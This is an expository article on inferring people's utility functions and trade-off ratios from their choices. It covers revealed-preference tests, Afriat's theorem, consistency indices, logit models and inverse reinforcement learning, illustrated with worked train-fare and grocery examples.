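# Inferring a person's utility function from their choices, and reading its trade-offs

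## What it means to infer a utility function from choices

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use such functions to describe how people choose between options such as jobs, routes and medical treatments. In textbook problems the function is given, and the student works out which option the person will take. In practice the function is unknown, so researchers start with a record of choices and try to work backwards to a function that could have produced them. This is called the inverse problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the best available evidence for it as "a log of decisions made by someone who knew what they were doing". The assumption that the person knew what they were doing is an important one.

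According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists before the twentieth century largely took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and preferred options to be the ones that gave more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not fully accept his proposal, but the practice of inferring preferences from behaviour remained.

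### A choice between two trains

Take a traveller who can catch a fast train (30 minutes, 8 euros) or a slow one (50 minutes, 5 euros). Suppose her utility falls by 0.05 for every minute and by 0.25 for every euro:

$$U = -0.05 \times \text{minutes} - 0.25 \times \text{euros}$$

The fast train scores −1.5 − 2.0 = −3.5 and the slow one scores −2.5 − 1.25 = −3.75. Both scores are negative because she prefers to spend less time and less money, and she takes the fast train because −3.5 is higher.

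Dividing one coefficient by the other gives the trade-off ratio, the amount of one attribute she would give up for one unit of another. Here it is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20 euros a minute, or 12 euros an hour. Because she is giving up money, the ratio is also her willingness to pay for time. The 20 minutes saved are worth 4 euros to her and cost 3, so she gains the equivalent of 1 euro.

Suppose an observer sees her choice but not the coefficients. If she always takes the better option, the observer can conclude that 20 minutes are worth at least 3 euros to her, or at least 9 euros an hour. If the fast train costs 10 euros on another day and she takes the slow one, 20 minutes are worth at most 5 euros to her, or at most 15 euros an hour. The true figure of 12 lies in that range, but so do 10 and 14. Choices at other fares would narrow the range further.

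The figure of 12 euros is realistic. In *Values of Time, Reliability and Comfort in the Netherlands 2022*, Kouwenhoven, Muller and colleagues (2023) asked more than 9,700 people to choose between hypothetical trips, then fitted models with a linear utility to the answers. The estimated value of an hour was 12.05 euros for train commuters, 17.96 for business travellers by train and 8.64 for train trips with other purposes. These are averages over people who differ widely, and higher earners tend to pay more for time. Dutch planners use the averages in cost-benefit analyses of large transport projects, where time savings are commonly among the most important benefits.

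### What the numbers mean

If the utilities −3.5 and −3.75 are meant to show only that she prefers the fast train, then 2 and 1 would do just as well, and so would 1,000 and 7. Utility in this sense is ordinal, meaning that any numbers in the same order represent her preference equally well.

Such rescaling doesn't change the trade-off ratio. At 9 euros the fast train would score −1.5 − 2.25 = −3.75, the same as the slow one at 5 euros. Any function that matches her ranking must give these two trips the same score, and therefore value 20 minutes at 4 euros. For this reason, a trade-off ratio is usually safer to read from a fitted utility function than any single score.

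Cardinal utility carries more information than ordinal utility because the sizes of the gaps between utilities are also meaningful. The usual way to measure these gaps is to offer gambles, a method Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. Suppose the fare is fixed and our traveller is indifferent between a certain 50-minute ride and a risky connection that takes 30 minutes with probability 2/3 and 90 minutes with probability 1/3. If she maximises expected utility, the utility of the 50-minute ride is two-thirds of the way from that of the 90-minute ride to that of the 30-minute one, so going from 50 to 90 minutes is twice as bad for her as going from 30 to 50. A second traveller who dreads long delays might want a 9/10 chance of the quick ride before accepting the gamble, which would make going from 50 to 90 minutes nine times as bad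 for him as going from 30 to 50. Both travellers rank the three rides identically, so the same ordinal utility function would describe them both.

### Choices people make and choices they say they would make

The choices can be revealed or stated. Revealed choices are ones people actually made, such as buying a ticket or taking a job. Stated choices are answers about hypothetical options, like those in the Dutch survey.

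Revealed choices are ones people actually made. But as Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, hidden traits often shape both a person's situation and what they do in it. People who hate long journeys may well move to towns with fast trains. Comparing them with people elsewhere then mixes up the effect of the train with the kind of person who lives near it. A survey avoids this because the researcher sets the times and fares, and can even ask about a line that nobody has built. But people do not always do what they say they would, a discrepancy economists call hypothetical bias.

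The bias can be large. In 2016 the American Health and Retirement Study asked some respondents under 65 how likely they were to be working two years later under hypothetical states of health, and in 2018 it recorded their actual health and work. Their answers imply that poor health raises the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Méango and colleagues estimated smaller effects from actual behaviour, with larger effects among people in their fifties than among those close to retirement.

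One method combines stated answers with actual choices, using the stated answers as clues to what sort of person is answering. Someone who reports a 90% chance of taking a job at any wage differs from someone who reports 90% at a high wage and 10% otherwise, even if both exaggerate. The combined estimates were close to those from actual choices. The method's main assumption is that the stated answers capture the relevant hidden traits. If they do, hypothetical bias was the bigger problem in this case.

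Travel researchers also pool the two kinds of data. *SP survey 2025 on mode, route and departure time choices* (Schmid, Ruyssen and colleagues, 2026) does so for Switzerland, and its preliminary models suggest a higher value of travel time than in earlier Swiss surveys.

### Three assumptions behind every method

Inferring a person's utility function from their choices requires a model of how they choose. This is true even when the data are simple, as in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), where they are pairs of options with the human's pick marked in each. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes the inference as inverting a model of decision-making, from observed choices back to a probability distribution over utility functions. That model has to specify the form of the utility function, the rule that turns utility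 into choice, what the person knew, and what they could have chosen.

The utility function in the train example is a straight line, so the fiftieth minute of travel lowers utility as much as the tenth. A straight line would poorly describe a traveller who is happy with any trip under an hour and miserable on longer ones. Fitting it to her choices would still produce a value per minute, but that value would depend mostly on which trips the researcher observed.

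**The rule that turns utility into choice.** Suppose the traveller takes the slow train once, at the original fares. If she always picks the better option, this proves that her hour is worth no more than 9 euros. Few people are so consistent, and most methods therefore allow for some randomness. The most common choice is the logit rule, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it with an extra parameter:

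$$P(\text{option}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{utility})$$

A high β describes a person who nearly always takes the best option. As β goes to infinity, each choice implies that the chosen option has at least as much utility as every available alternative. With a low β, the one trip on the slow train is only weak evidence about the person's utilities.

**The inference depends on what the person knew and could have chosen.** Suppose the traveller wrongly believes the fast train costs 10 euros. She then scores it at −1.5 − 2.5 = −4.0, so she takes the slow train at −3.75. An observer who assumes she knew the real fare sees her refuse to pay 3 euros to save 20 minutes and concludes that she values an hour at less than 9 euros, when she values it at 12. The observer would make the same mistake if they didn't know that the fast train was full or missing from her app.

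Sometimes the observer has to imagine all the options a person had. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who switches a robot off, which is informative because the person could have left it running. When someone demonstrates a task, the alternatives are all the other ways of performing it. The demonstration is rich evidence because it suggests that the person preferred this way to every other, but Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who imagines the wrong set of alternatives may infer the wrong preferences.

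If any of these three assumptions is wrong, the error tends to end up in the estimated utilities, where it looks like a fact about the person. Even when all three are right, more than one utility function usually fits the same choices.

### When one choice leads to another

Many decisions change the situation in which a person makes the next one. Researchers describe these with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.

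Consider someone who decides every year whether to keep an old car or replace it. The state is the age and condition of the car, and the actions are keeping and replacing. Transition probabilities are the chances of each condition next year, given this year's condition and action. The reward is the utility of a single year: the convenience of the car minus what it costs. The discount factor β (a different quantity from the β in the logit rule) is a number between 0 and 1 for how much next year counts compared with this one. The owner is assumed to choose so as to make the expected value of

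$$r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \dots$$

as large as possible, where $r_0$ is this year's reward, $r_1$ next year's, and so on.

Suppose a car owner gets a reward of 10 this year if she keeps her car, but there is a 30% chance that it breaks down next year, which has a reward of −20. If she replaces it, she gets a reward of 6 this year and no breakdown. Everything else is equal. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the car is worth 10 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.6, which is less than 6, so she replaces it. An observer who looked only at the current year would wrongly conclude that she gets more out of a new car this year than out of the old one.

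The inverse problem is harder here because a choice reflects what the person expects as well as what they like. Kang notes that the log contains states, actions and next states, but never the rewards. Machine-learning researchers call inferring rewards from such a log "inverse reinforcement learning", and econometricians call it "dynamic discrete choice". In the econometric version, choices look random because the owner sees things that the observer does not, such as a rattle in the gearbox.

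### Who wants such functions

Economists infer utility functions mainly to predict what people would do under a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to simulate the market under other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

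Engineers have a different difficulty, which is that some rewards are hard to write down. The reward in chess is easy to specify as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody knows how to write down the reward for scrambling an egg properly. It is easier to learn that reward from people who can scramble eggs. The largest published application of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a route preference function with 360 million parameters. Route quality improved by 16 to 24%.

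Researchers of moral judgement use the same tools to study how people weigh one person's need against another's. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) asks who should get humanitarian aid first when there is too little for everyone. Development aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, and software increasingly ranks the households that apply for it. Nowak argues that a rule written in code should reflect the judgement of many cultures, and built a model to learn the weights of seven ethical criteria from people's choices. Nowak has so far trained it only on a simulated population, because real preference data come with "no answer key". If a model trained on real choices gives one criterion more weight than another, there is no independent record of the true weights to compare it with.

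### Faithful to what?

Since there is no known true utility function to check an inferred one against, we have to decide what the inferred function should match. Accurate prediction is the easiest standard to set, but it is not enough. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden forecast use of BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. As McFadden recalled in Access Magazine in 2002, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. Yet McFadden thought the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. A planner who used the same model to decide how much station parking to build would probably have built too little.

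The BART model lacked process faithfulness, which is agreement between a model's terms and the considerations and rules that produced the choices. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), Cousins, Keswani and colleagues study this property in decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that some people treat having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, so one child counts as much as four. Others count how many features favour each patient. A linear model cannot represent the yes-or-no rule, and a neural network might reproduce it without making it visible.

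Some economists take the behaviourist view that preferences only summarise patterns of choice, so there is no inner process that the summary could misrepresent. This view is easy to defend while circumstances stay the same, but harder when the purpose is to predict behaviour under a new tax or to give a patient the reasons for a decision.

Welfare faithfulness means that the recovered utility matches what the person wants or would endorse on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her refusal is weak evidence about whether she wants an apple. People also choose out of concern for others, from a sense of justice or by mistake. The encyclopedia concludes that preferences probably cannot be tied closely to both choice and welfare.

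A utility function can describe a person's choices accurately without reflecting how she wants to choose. Suppose the traveller chooses trains only by fare, a habit from years when she had little money, and now wishes she would stop. A model with fare as its only term would describe her decisions exactly, but anyone who used it to choose trains for her would keep putting her on the slow one.

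## Testing whether any utility function fits the choices

In the train example, the observer assumed that utility was a straight line and only had to find its coefficients. If that assumption is wrong, the coefficients will be misleading. It is more cautious to check first whether any utility function could have produced the choices. Economists do this with revealed-preference tests, which use a record of what a person bought at different prices and assume that she would always rather have more. The tests don't require a formula for utility or a random term.

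### From Samuelson to Afriat

Suppose a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have had another for the same money or less. The first bundle is then revealed preferred to the second. If the second was strictly cheaper, the preference is strict, because she could have bought the second bundle and spent the change on a little more of something. In symbols, if she buys bundle $x^t$ at prices $p^t$, then $x^t$ is revealed preferred to $x^s$ when

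$$p^t \cdot x^t \geq p^t \cdot x^s$$

and strictly revealed preferred when the left side is larger.

Samuelson's 1938 proposal included a condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, that no two different bundles may each be revealed preferred to the other. This condition is not enough in general to recover a utility function, because someone can choose A over B, B over C and C over A without reversing any single pair. Samuelson believed it was enough, according to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003). Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom of 1950 rules out cycles of every length. But it is slightly too strict, because it does not allow indifference curves (lines joining bundles that a person likes equally) to have flat parts, as *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) explains.

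In 1967, Sydney Afriat found a condition that allows such ties. Varian (1982) named it the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*. GARP holds if bundle B is never strictly revealed preferred to bundle A when a chain of revealed preferences leads from A to B.

Anyone who maximises a utility function and always wants more will obviously satisfy GARP. Afriat's theorem is the surprising converse. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits all of them. Both are equivalent to the existence of numbers $u^t$ and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, one pair for each purchase, that solve the Afriat inequalities:

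$$u^s \leq u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) \quad \text{for all } s, t$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and the multiplier $\lambda^t$ is roughly the utility of one more euro on that occasion. The utility of bundle s can exceed that of bundle t by at most $\lambda^t$ times the extra money bundle s would have cost on occasion t. If bundle s would have cost less, its utility must be lower.

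A computer can look for such numbers by linear programming. Once it has them, it can build a utility function:

$$U(x) = \min_t \left[ u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right]$$

Each expression in brackets is a plane that rises with the bundle's cost at one day's prices, and a bundle's utility is the height of the lowest plane above it. At $x^t$, the bundle she bought on day t, plane t has height $u^t$, and the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other plane is lower, so $U(x^t) = u^t$. Any other bundle she could have afforded that day costs no more than $x^t$, so plane t is no higher than $u^t$ there. U is never higher than plane t, so none of these bundles has higher utility than $x^t$.

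The function is concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles scores at least as high as the average of their scores. If the shopper's purchases fit any utility function in which a little more of something is always better, they also fit a concave one, so no finite record of this kind could show that her utility isn't concave.

The theorem needs the assumption that she wants more, because without it a function that gives every bundle the same score would fit any purchases. It also assumes that she can buy any quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a utility maximiser who can buy only whole units may violate GARP, but not if she can also spend money on a divisible good, even one the observer doesn't see.

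### Two purchases that fit almost anything

On Monday rice costs 1 euro a kilo and beans cost 2, and our shopper buys 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, or (4,1). On Tuesday the prices are swapped and she buys (1,4). She spends 6 euros each day. Tuesday's bundle would have cost 1 + 8 = 9 euros on Monday, and Monday's bundle would also have cost 9 euros on Tuesday. Since she could not afford either bundle when she bought the other, neither is revealed preferred to the other, and GARP holds.

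The Afriat inequalities are

$$u^2 \leq u^1 + 3\lambda^1 \quad \text{and} \quad u^1 \leq u^2 + 3\lambda^2$$

With both multipliers set to 1, any gap $u^2 - u^1$ from −3 to 3 is allowed. She may prefer Monday's bundle, or Tuesday's, or like them equally. With larger multipliers the gap can be larger still. If we set both utilities to 0, the constructed function is

$$U = \min(\text{rice} + 2\,\text{beans} - 6,\;\; 2\,\text{rice} + \text{beans} - 6)$$

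which scores both bundles at 0. With $u^2 = 3$ we would get another function that fits just as well and ranks Tuesday's bundle higher.

Fostel and colleagues show that this holds generally. If none of the bundles was affordable when another was bought, any ranking of them matches some utility function that fits the choices. A person can therefore pass the test without revealing how she ranks any of the bundles she bought. The authors caution against "imputing too much meaning" to the constructed function.

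### Reading trade-offs from the purchases

We can work out some of the shopper's trade-offs even though we don't know how she ranks the two bundles. On Monday a kilo of rice cost as much as half a kilo of beans. If she had valued it at more than half a kilo of beans, she would have bought more rice and fewer beans, and if she had valued it at less, she would have done the opposite. So her trade-off ratio at (4,1) equals the price ratio, 0.5 kilos of beans for a kilo of rice. By the same reasoning, it is 2 at (1,4). These ratios are exact because the shopper can adjust her purchases gram by gram. The traveller's choice gave only a range for the value of her time because she had just two trains to choose from.

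Everyone who buys some rice and some beans at Monday's prices has the same trade-off ratio at the bundle they buy, even though their bundles differ, so the price ratio isn't specific to her.

The argument also requires a smooth utility function. If she bought the same bundle at two different price ratios, no smooth function could fit her choices, because her indifference curve would need two slopes at that bundle. The curve would have a kink there, and her trade-off ratio would depend on whether she was gaining or losing rice.

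Varian showed how to recover preferences without assuming a formula. The usual method puts bounds on the indifference curve through a bundle she never bought. For example, (2,2) would have cost 6 euros on either day, so she could have bought it both times. She chose (4,1) and (1,4) instead, so each of those is at least as good. Now suppose that at (2,2) she would give up only a quarter of a kilo of beans for a kilo of rice, and that extra rice does not become more valuable to her as she gets more of it. Moving to (4,1) would then make her worse off, because she would give up a whole kilo of beans for two kilos of rice. But (4,1) is at least as good, so her trade-off ratio at (2,2) must be at least 0.5. By the same reasoning with (1,4), it can't be more than 2.

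That is a fourfold range, which the constructed utility function doesn't show because its ratio jumps from 2 to 0.5 as rice overtakes beans. A trade-off read from one side of the kink would reflect the method's choice of planes. Crawford and De Rock acknowledge the complaint that revealed-preference bounds can be too wide to be useful, but point out that the bounds narrow with more observations and would meet if the observer saw purchases at every combination of prices and budgets.

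The same reasoning can be used to forecast her choices. Suppose that on Wednesday both goods cost 1 euro per kilo and she has 5 euros to spend, so she can afford either of her earlier bundles. If she bought 4.5 kilos of rice and 0.5 of beans, she would be choosing that bundle over (4,1). But on Monday she chose (4,1) when the new bundle would have cost only 5.50 euros. To stay consistent, she has to buy between 1 and 4 kilos of rice. This forecast requires no assumptions about the shape of her utility function beyond those in Afriat's theorem.

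### Measuring how inconsistent someone is

Now swap the purchases. On Monday, with rice at 1 euro and beans at 2, she buys (1,4) for 9 euros when (4,1) would have cost 6. On Tuesday, with the prices reversed, she buys (4,1) for 9 euros when (1,4) would have cost 6. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which is a cycle. The Afriat inequalities become

$$u^2 \leq u^1 - 3\lambda^1 \quad \text{and} \quad u^1 \leq u^2 - 3\lambda^2$$

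and adding them gives $0 \leq -3(\lambda^1 + \lambda^2)$, which is impossible when both multipliers are positive. No increasing utility function fits. She also wasted money: she paid 18 euros for two bundles that would have cost 12 if she had bought each on the other day.

An all-or-nothing test is harsh on people who make small slips, so economists usually measure the size of the violation. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index does this by shrinking the budgets. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count one bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the second cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent:

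$$e\, p^t \cdot x^t \geq p^t \cdot x^s$$

The index is the highest e at which no cycles remain. In our example, each 9-euro budget has to shrink to 6 euros, so the index is 2/3. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

Varian's index allows a different adjustment for each purchase, which shows where the inefficiency lies. The Houtman-Maks index is based on the largest consistent set of choices, so in our example we would keep one purchase and drop the other. The money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from the person, which is 6 euros here. Afriat's index is the easiest to interpret, but one large mistake can lower it more than many small ones.

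### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured the consistency of choices made by 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each person made 25 decisions, dividing points between two accounts by choosing a spot on a budget line. The line's slope set how many points in one account the person gave up for each point added to the other, so it acted as a price ratio. After each decision, the computer picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the person 25 cents per point.

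The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's violations. Choi and colleagues report that 22.8% of people had no violations, so most people were not exactly maximising a utility function, though 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested. The researchers also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random. These simulated people scored 0.659 on average and all violated GARP, so the test was hard to pass by luck, and most of the real people were clearly not choosing at random.

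Consistency scores averaged 0.920 among people aged 16 to 34 and 0.843 among those over 65. People with more education and higher incomes also scored somewhat higher. Households had 15 to 19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the score of the person in charge of their finances. This association hardly changed when Choi and colleagues controlled for past income, attitudes to risk and other traits. It is still a correlation, but it suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment.

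A person can score high and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1, because a utility function that counts only blue points fits those choices. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so putting everything in the more expensive one is a mistake. To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's 25 choices with the accounts swapped, and tested all 50 together. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Even consistent and sensible choices may not show what a person wants.

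### Why there is often no best-fitting utility

*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Lanier and Quah, 2024) shows that when a person's choices aren't perfectly consistent, there is usually no best-fitting utility function within the broad class of continuous, increasing functions.

A small change to our cycle illustrates the problem. Suppose rice costs 3 euros on Tuesday instead of 2. She now pays 13 euros for (4,1) when (1,4) would have cost 7. On Monday she still pays 9 euros for (1,4) when (4,1) would have cost 6. The easiest way to break the cycle is to discount Monday's choice by shrinking both budgets to just under two-thirds. Monday's 9 euros then become slightly less than 6, so (4,1) no longer counts as affordable. Tuesday's choice still counts, because the reduced budget covers the 7 euros for (1,4). A utility function that assigns (4,1) a higher value than (1,4) fits what remains.

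At exactly two-thirds, however, (4,1) is affordable again on Monday. A function would have to score (1,4) at least as high as (4,1) because of Monday and strictly lower because of Tuesday. So there are functions with a misfit as close to one-third as we like, but none with a misfit of exactly one-third. In the original cycle, a function could reach the limit because both days' comparisons became ties at the same point, and a function that is indifferent between the bundles satisfies both. Lanier and Quah prove that such cases are exceptional for this measure of misfit and three other standard ones.

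The indices have a related flaw. Suppose someone buys (4,4) at prices (2,1), when (2,5) would have been cheaper, and then buys (2,5) at prices (1,2), when (4,4) would have cost the same. These choices violate GARP. If her first bundle had contained slightly less rice and slightly more beans, she could not quite have afforded it the second time, and her choices would have been consistent. An index that gives a perfect score to consistent data and no other must therefore change abruptly between two almost identical sets of purchases. Afriat's index avoids this by giving both a perfect score, so a score of 1 does not quite guarantee consistency. The error is mild because a tiny change in the purchases would make them consistent.

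The lack of a best-fitting function is more serious for anyone who wants to read off preferences, because software will still return a function. That function may come from a narrower family, or it may be wherever the search stopped. Lanier and Quah instead look for what all sufficiently good functions have in common. One bundle is robustly preferred to another if, beyond some level of fit, every function ranks it at least as high. In the example with rice at 3 euros, every function that fits nearly as well as possible ranks (4,1) above (1,4), so (4,1) is robustly preferred even though no function fits best. Another option is to restrict the family. For instance, best-fitting functions do exist among homothetic utilities, where doubling both bundles never changes which one is preferred. But the result then depends on the restriction as well as the purchases.

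### Does more data lead to the true utility?

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility* that the uniqueness results that often reassure theorists do not guarantee that these difficulties fade as the number of choices grows. Such results state that only one utility function of a certain type, apart from its unit and zero point, represents a person's preferences.

Recall the traveller who was indifferent between a certain 50-minute ride and a gamble between 30 and 90 minutes. Her utilities for rides of 30, 50 and 90 minutes can be written as 3, 2 and 0. Suppose an analyst who has seen k of her choices reports the utilities

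$$1 + \tfrac{3}{k}, \quad 1 + \tfrac{2}{k}, \quad 1$$

For every k, these numbers represent her preferences over gambles perfectly. Going from 50 to 90 minutes is always twice as bad as going from 30 to 50. But as k grows, all three utilities approach 1. The fitted functions therefore converge to one that misrepresents her preferences, because a person with that utility function wouldn't care how long the journey took.

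The trick uses the freedom to choose the unit and zero point, and rescaling the utilities does not always prevent it. In the version by Chambers and colleagues, the analyst rescales the utilities at every step to keep their overall size the same, yet the utilities still converge to those of someone indifferent between all the outcomes. Fixing both ends of the scale helps. If the worst outcome always gets 0 and the best always gets 1, our traveller's utilities are 1, 2/3 and 0 at every step.

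Chambers and colleagues study gambles over money, where it is safe to assume that people prefer more to less. They prove that, with the ends of the utility scale fixed, the inferred utility function converges to the true one whenever the inferred preferences converge to the true preferences. They also show that a suitable series of pairwise choices makes the inferred preferences converge. Even if the person makes random mistakes, the utility function that explains the most choices still converges to the true one, provided that the person picks the better option clearly more than half the time and the utility function's shape meets some further conditions.

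### From shoppers to radars

Engineers have recently adopted Afriat's test for inverse reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies it to a radar that adjusts its own settings to what it detects. An observer uses a drone to find out whether the radar is optimising something and, if so, what. The drone's manoeuvres serve as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. If the Afriat inequalities have a solution, the responses are consistent with maximising a utility function within a budget, and the observer can use the solutions to predict what the radar will do next.

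Classical inverse reinforcement learning, in the simple form that Krishnamurthy compares with Afriat's test, starts from behaviour known to be optimal and looks for costs or rewards that would make it so. Afriat's test first checks whether the behaviour is optimal. The observer can also choose manoeuvres that make the test more likely to detect a radar that isn't maximising anything. However, the basic test treats every response as a separate choice and does not account for how one action changes the options for the next.

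Krishnamurthy recommends keeping the whole set of utility functions that fit. He considers it not useful to pick a single one, for example by least squares, because utilities inferred this way are only ordinal. An exact test could reject a perfectly consistent radar because of a small error in measuring its responses, so he also develops a statistical version that allows for noise.

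## Estimating trade-offs from single choices

Our traveller may take the fast train on Monday and the slow one on Tuesday, although neither the times nor the fares have changed. A revealed-preference test would have to treat this as indifference or as a mistake. A random utility model explains it differently: something else changed between the two days, and the observer didn't see it. Perhaps she had heavy luggage on Monday, or met a friend on the slow train's platform on Tuesday. The model gives each option a total utility

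$$U = V + \varepsilon$$

where V is the systematic utility (−3.5 for the fast train and −3.75 for the slow one) and ε is a random term that stands for everything the observer can't see. The traveller takes the train with the higher total.

### From random noise to the logit rule

To turn utilities into probabilities, we need a distribution for the random terms. The usual choice is to draw each option's term independently from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, in which ε is below x with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (Huch and Keane, 2026) attributes this model's popularity to convenience. It leads to a simple formula for the probabilities, while alternatives such as correlated normal noise usually require simulation.

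Suppose the fast train's total utility happens to be x. The traveller takes it if the slow train's total is below x, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(x - V_S)})$. We multiply this by the density of the fast train's total at x and add up over all values of x:

$$P(\text{fast}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{V_F} e^{-x} \exp\left[-e^{-x}\left(e^{V_F} + e^{V_S}\right)\right] dx$$

Substituting $t = e^{-x}$ leaves an ordinary exponential integral, and the result is the logit rule:

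$$P(\text{fast}) = \int_0^{\infty} e^{V_F} \exp\left[-t\left(e^{V_F} + e^{V_S}\right)\right] dt = \frac{e^{V_F}}{e^{V_F} + e^{V_S}}$$

Kang proves that with more than two options, the denominator has one term for each. Our traveller takes the fast train with probability 0.56. This probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities, because under this rule the log odds equal $V_F - V_S$, which is 0.25 here.

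### Fitting the coefficients

Now suppose the observer has a very long record of her trips. On 1,000 of them the fast train cost 8 euros, and she took it 562 times. On another 1,000 it cost 10 euros, and she took it 438 times. The log odds are 0.25 and −0.25. If a minute lowers her utility by $b_t$ and a euro by $b_c$, then

$$20 b_t - 3 b_c = 0.25 \quad \text{and} \quad 20 b_t - 5 b_c = -0.25$$

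Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $b_c = 0.25$, and substituting that back gives $b_t = 0.05$. These are her true coefficients. With only one fare, the observer would have had one equation in two unknowns and could not have found either coefficient.

Real records contain many different times and fares, and no pair of coefficients satisfies every equation exactly. Researchers therefore choose the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. The probability of the whole record, called the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, and it is easier to work with its logarithm:

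$$\ln L(b) = \sum_n \ln P_n(\text{option chosen on trip } n \mid b)$$

When utility is linear in the coefficients, this function has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer can find the maximum by repeatedly moving uphill. At the maximum, the model's predicted average for each attribute equals the average in the recorded choices. She took each train on half of her trips, so her trips averaged 40 minutes, and the fitted model must also predict an average of 40 minutes.

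If some linear utility explains every choice, no set of coefficients fits best, because scaling them all up always improves the fit. The choices then only put bounds on the trade-off ratio, as they did for the perfectly consistent traveller.

### Taste and noise in one number

If we double both coefficients, the gap between the trains becomes 0.5 and the probability of taking the fast one rises to 0.62. The trade-off ratio is still 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 euros a minute. Halving the random influences on her choices would have had exactly the same effect. If the noise has size σ, the logit rule becomes

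$$P(\text{fast}) = \frac{e^{V_F/\sigma}}{e^{V_F/\sigma} + e^{V_S/\sigma}}$$

where 1/σ does the work of β in Jeon and colleagues' version. The data therefore determine $b_t/\sigma$ and $b_c/\sigma$ but never σ itself. Software sets σ to 1. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that this doesn't mean the scale of the noise doesn't exist, and that modellers should remember it when they apply a model in a new setting.

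Coefficients are therefore a poor basis for comparing people. If a second traveller's coefficients are −0.10 and −0.50, he may care twice as much about both time and money, or he may have fewer distractions. We can't tell which from his choices between trains. But the ratio of his coefficients is the same as hers, because σ cancels when we divide.

Datasets differ in the same way. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison of doctors' hypothetical and actual prescriptions of medicines for alcoholism. The two sets of coefficients differed only in scale, so comparing them directly would have made a difference in noise look like a difference in taste. For this reason, Haghani and colleagues recommend comparing ratios of coefficients in the second part of their review.

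### Reading a fitted model

The size of a coefficient doesn't show how important an attribute is, because it depends on the units. The traveller's cost coefficient is five times her time coefficient when fares are in euros and times in minutes, but measuring fares in cents would shrink the cost coefficient from −0.25 to −0.0025. Even in fixed units, an attribute's influence depends on how much it varies between the options. Between the two trains, the 20-minute difference changes utility by 1.0 and the 3-euro difference changes it by 0.75, so time matters slightly more. If all trains took between 30 and 32 minutes, fares would almost entirely determine her choice, even though the coefficients were the same.

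The trade-off ratio is a single number only if utility is linear in both attributes. Suppose each minute of a journey is more unpleasant than the last, and t minutes lower utility by $0.02t + 0.0005t^2$. An extra minute then lowers utility by 0.05 at 30 minutes and by 0.07 at 50. With the same cost coefficient, her time is worth 12 euros an hour on the short trip and 16.80 on the long one. A report of such a model should give the ratio and the journey length at which it holds.

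An interaction term lets one variable change the effect of another. Higher earners may mind a euro less, so a researcher might let the cost coefficient be −0.25 for people with average pay and −0.20 for people who earn 1,000 euros a month more. If both groups have the same time coefficient, the second group's ratio is 15 euros an hour. The −0.25 in the output is then the effect of cost at average pay only.

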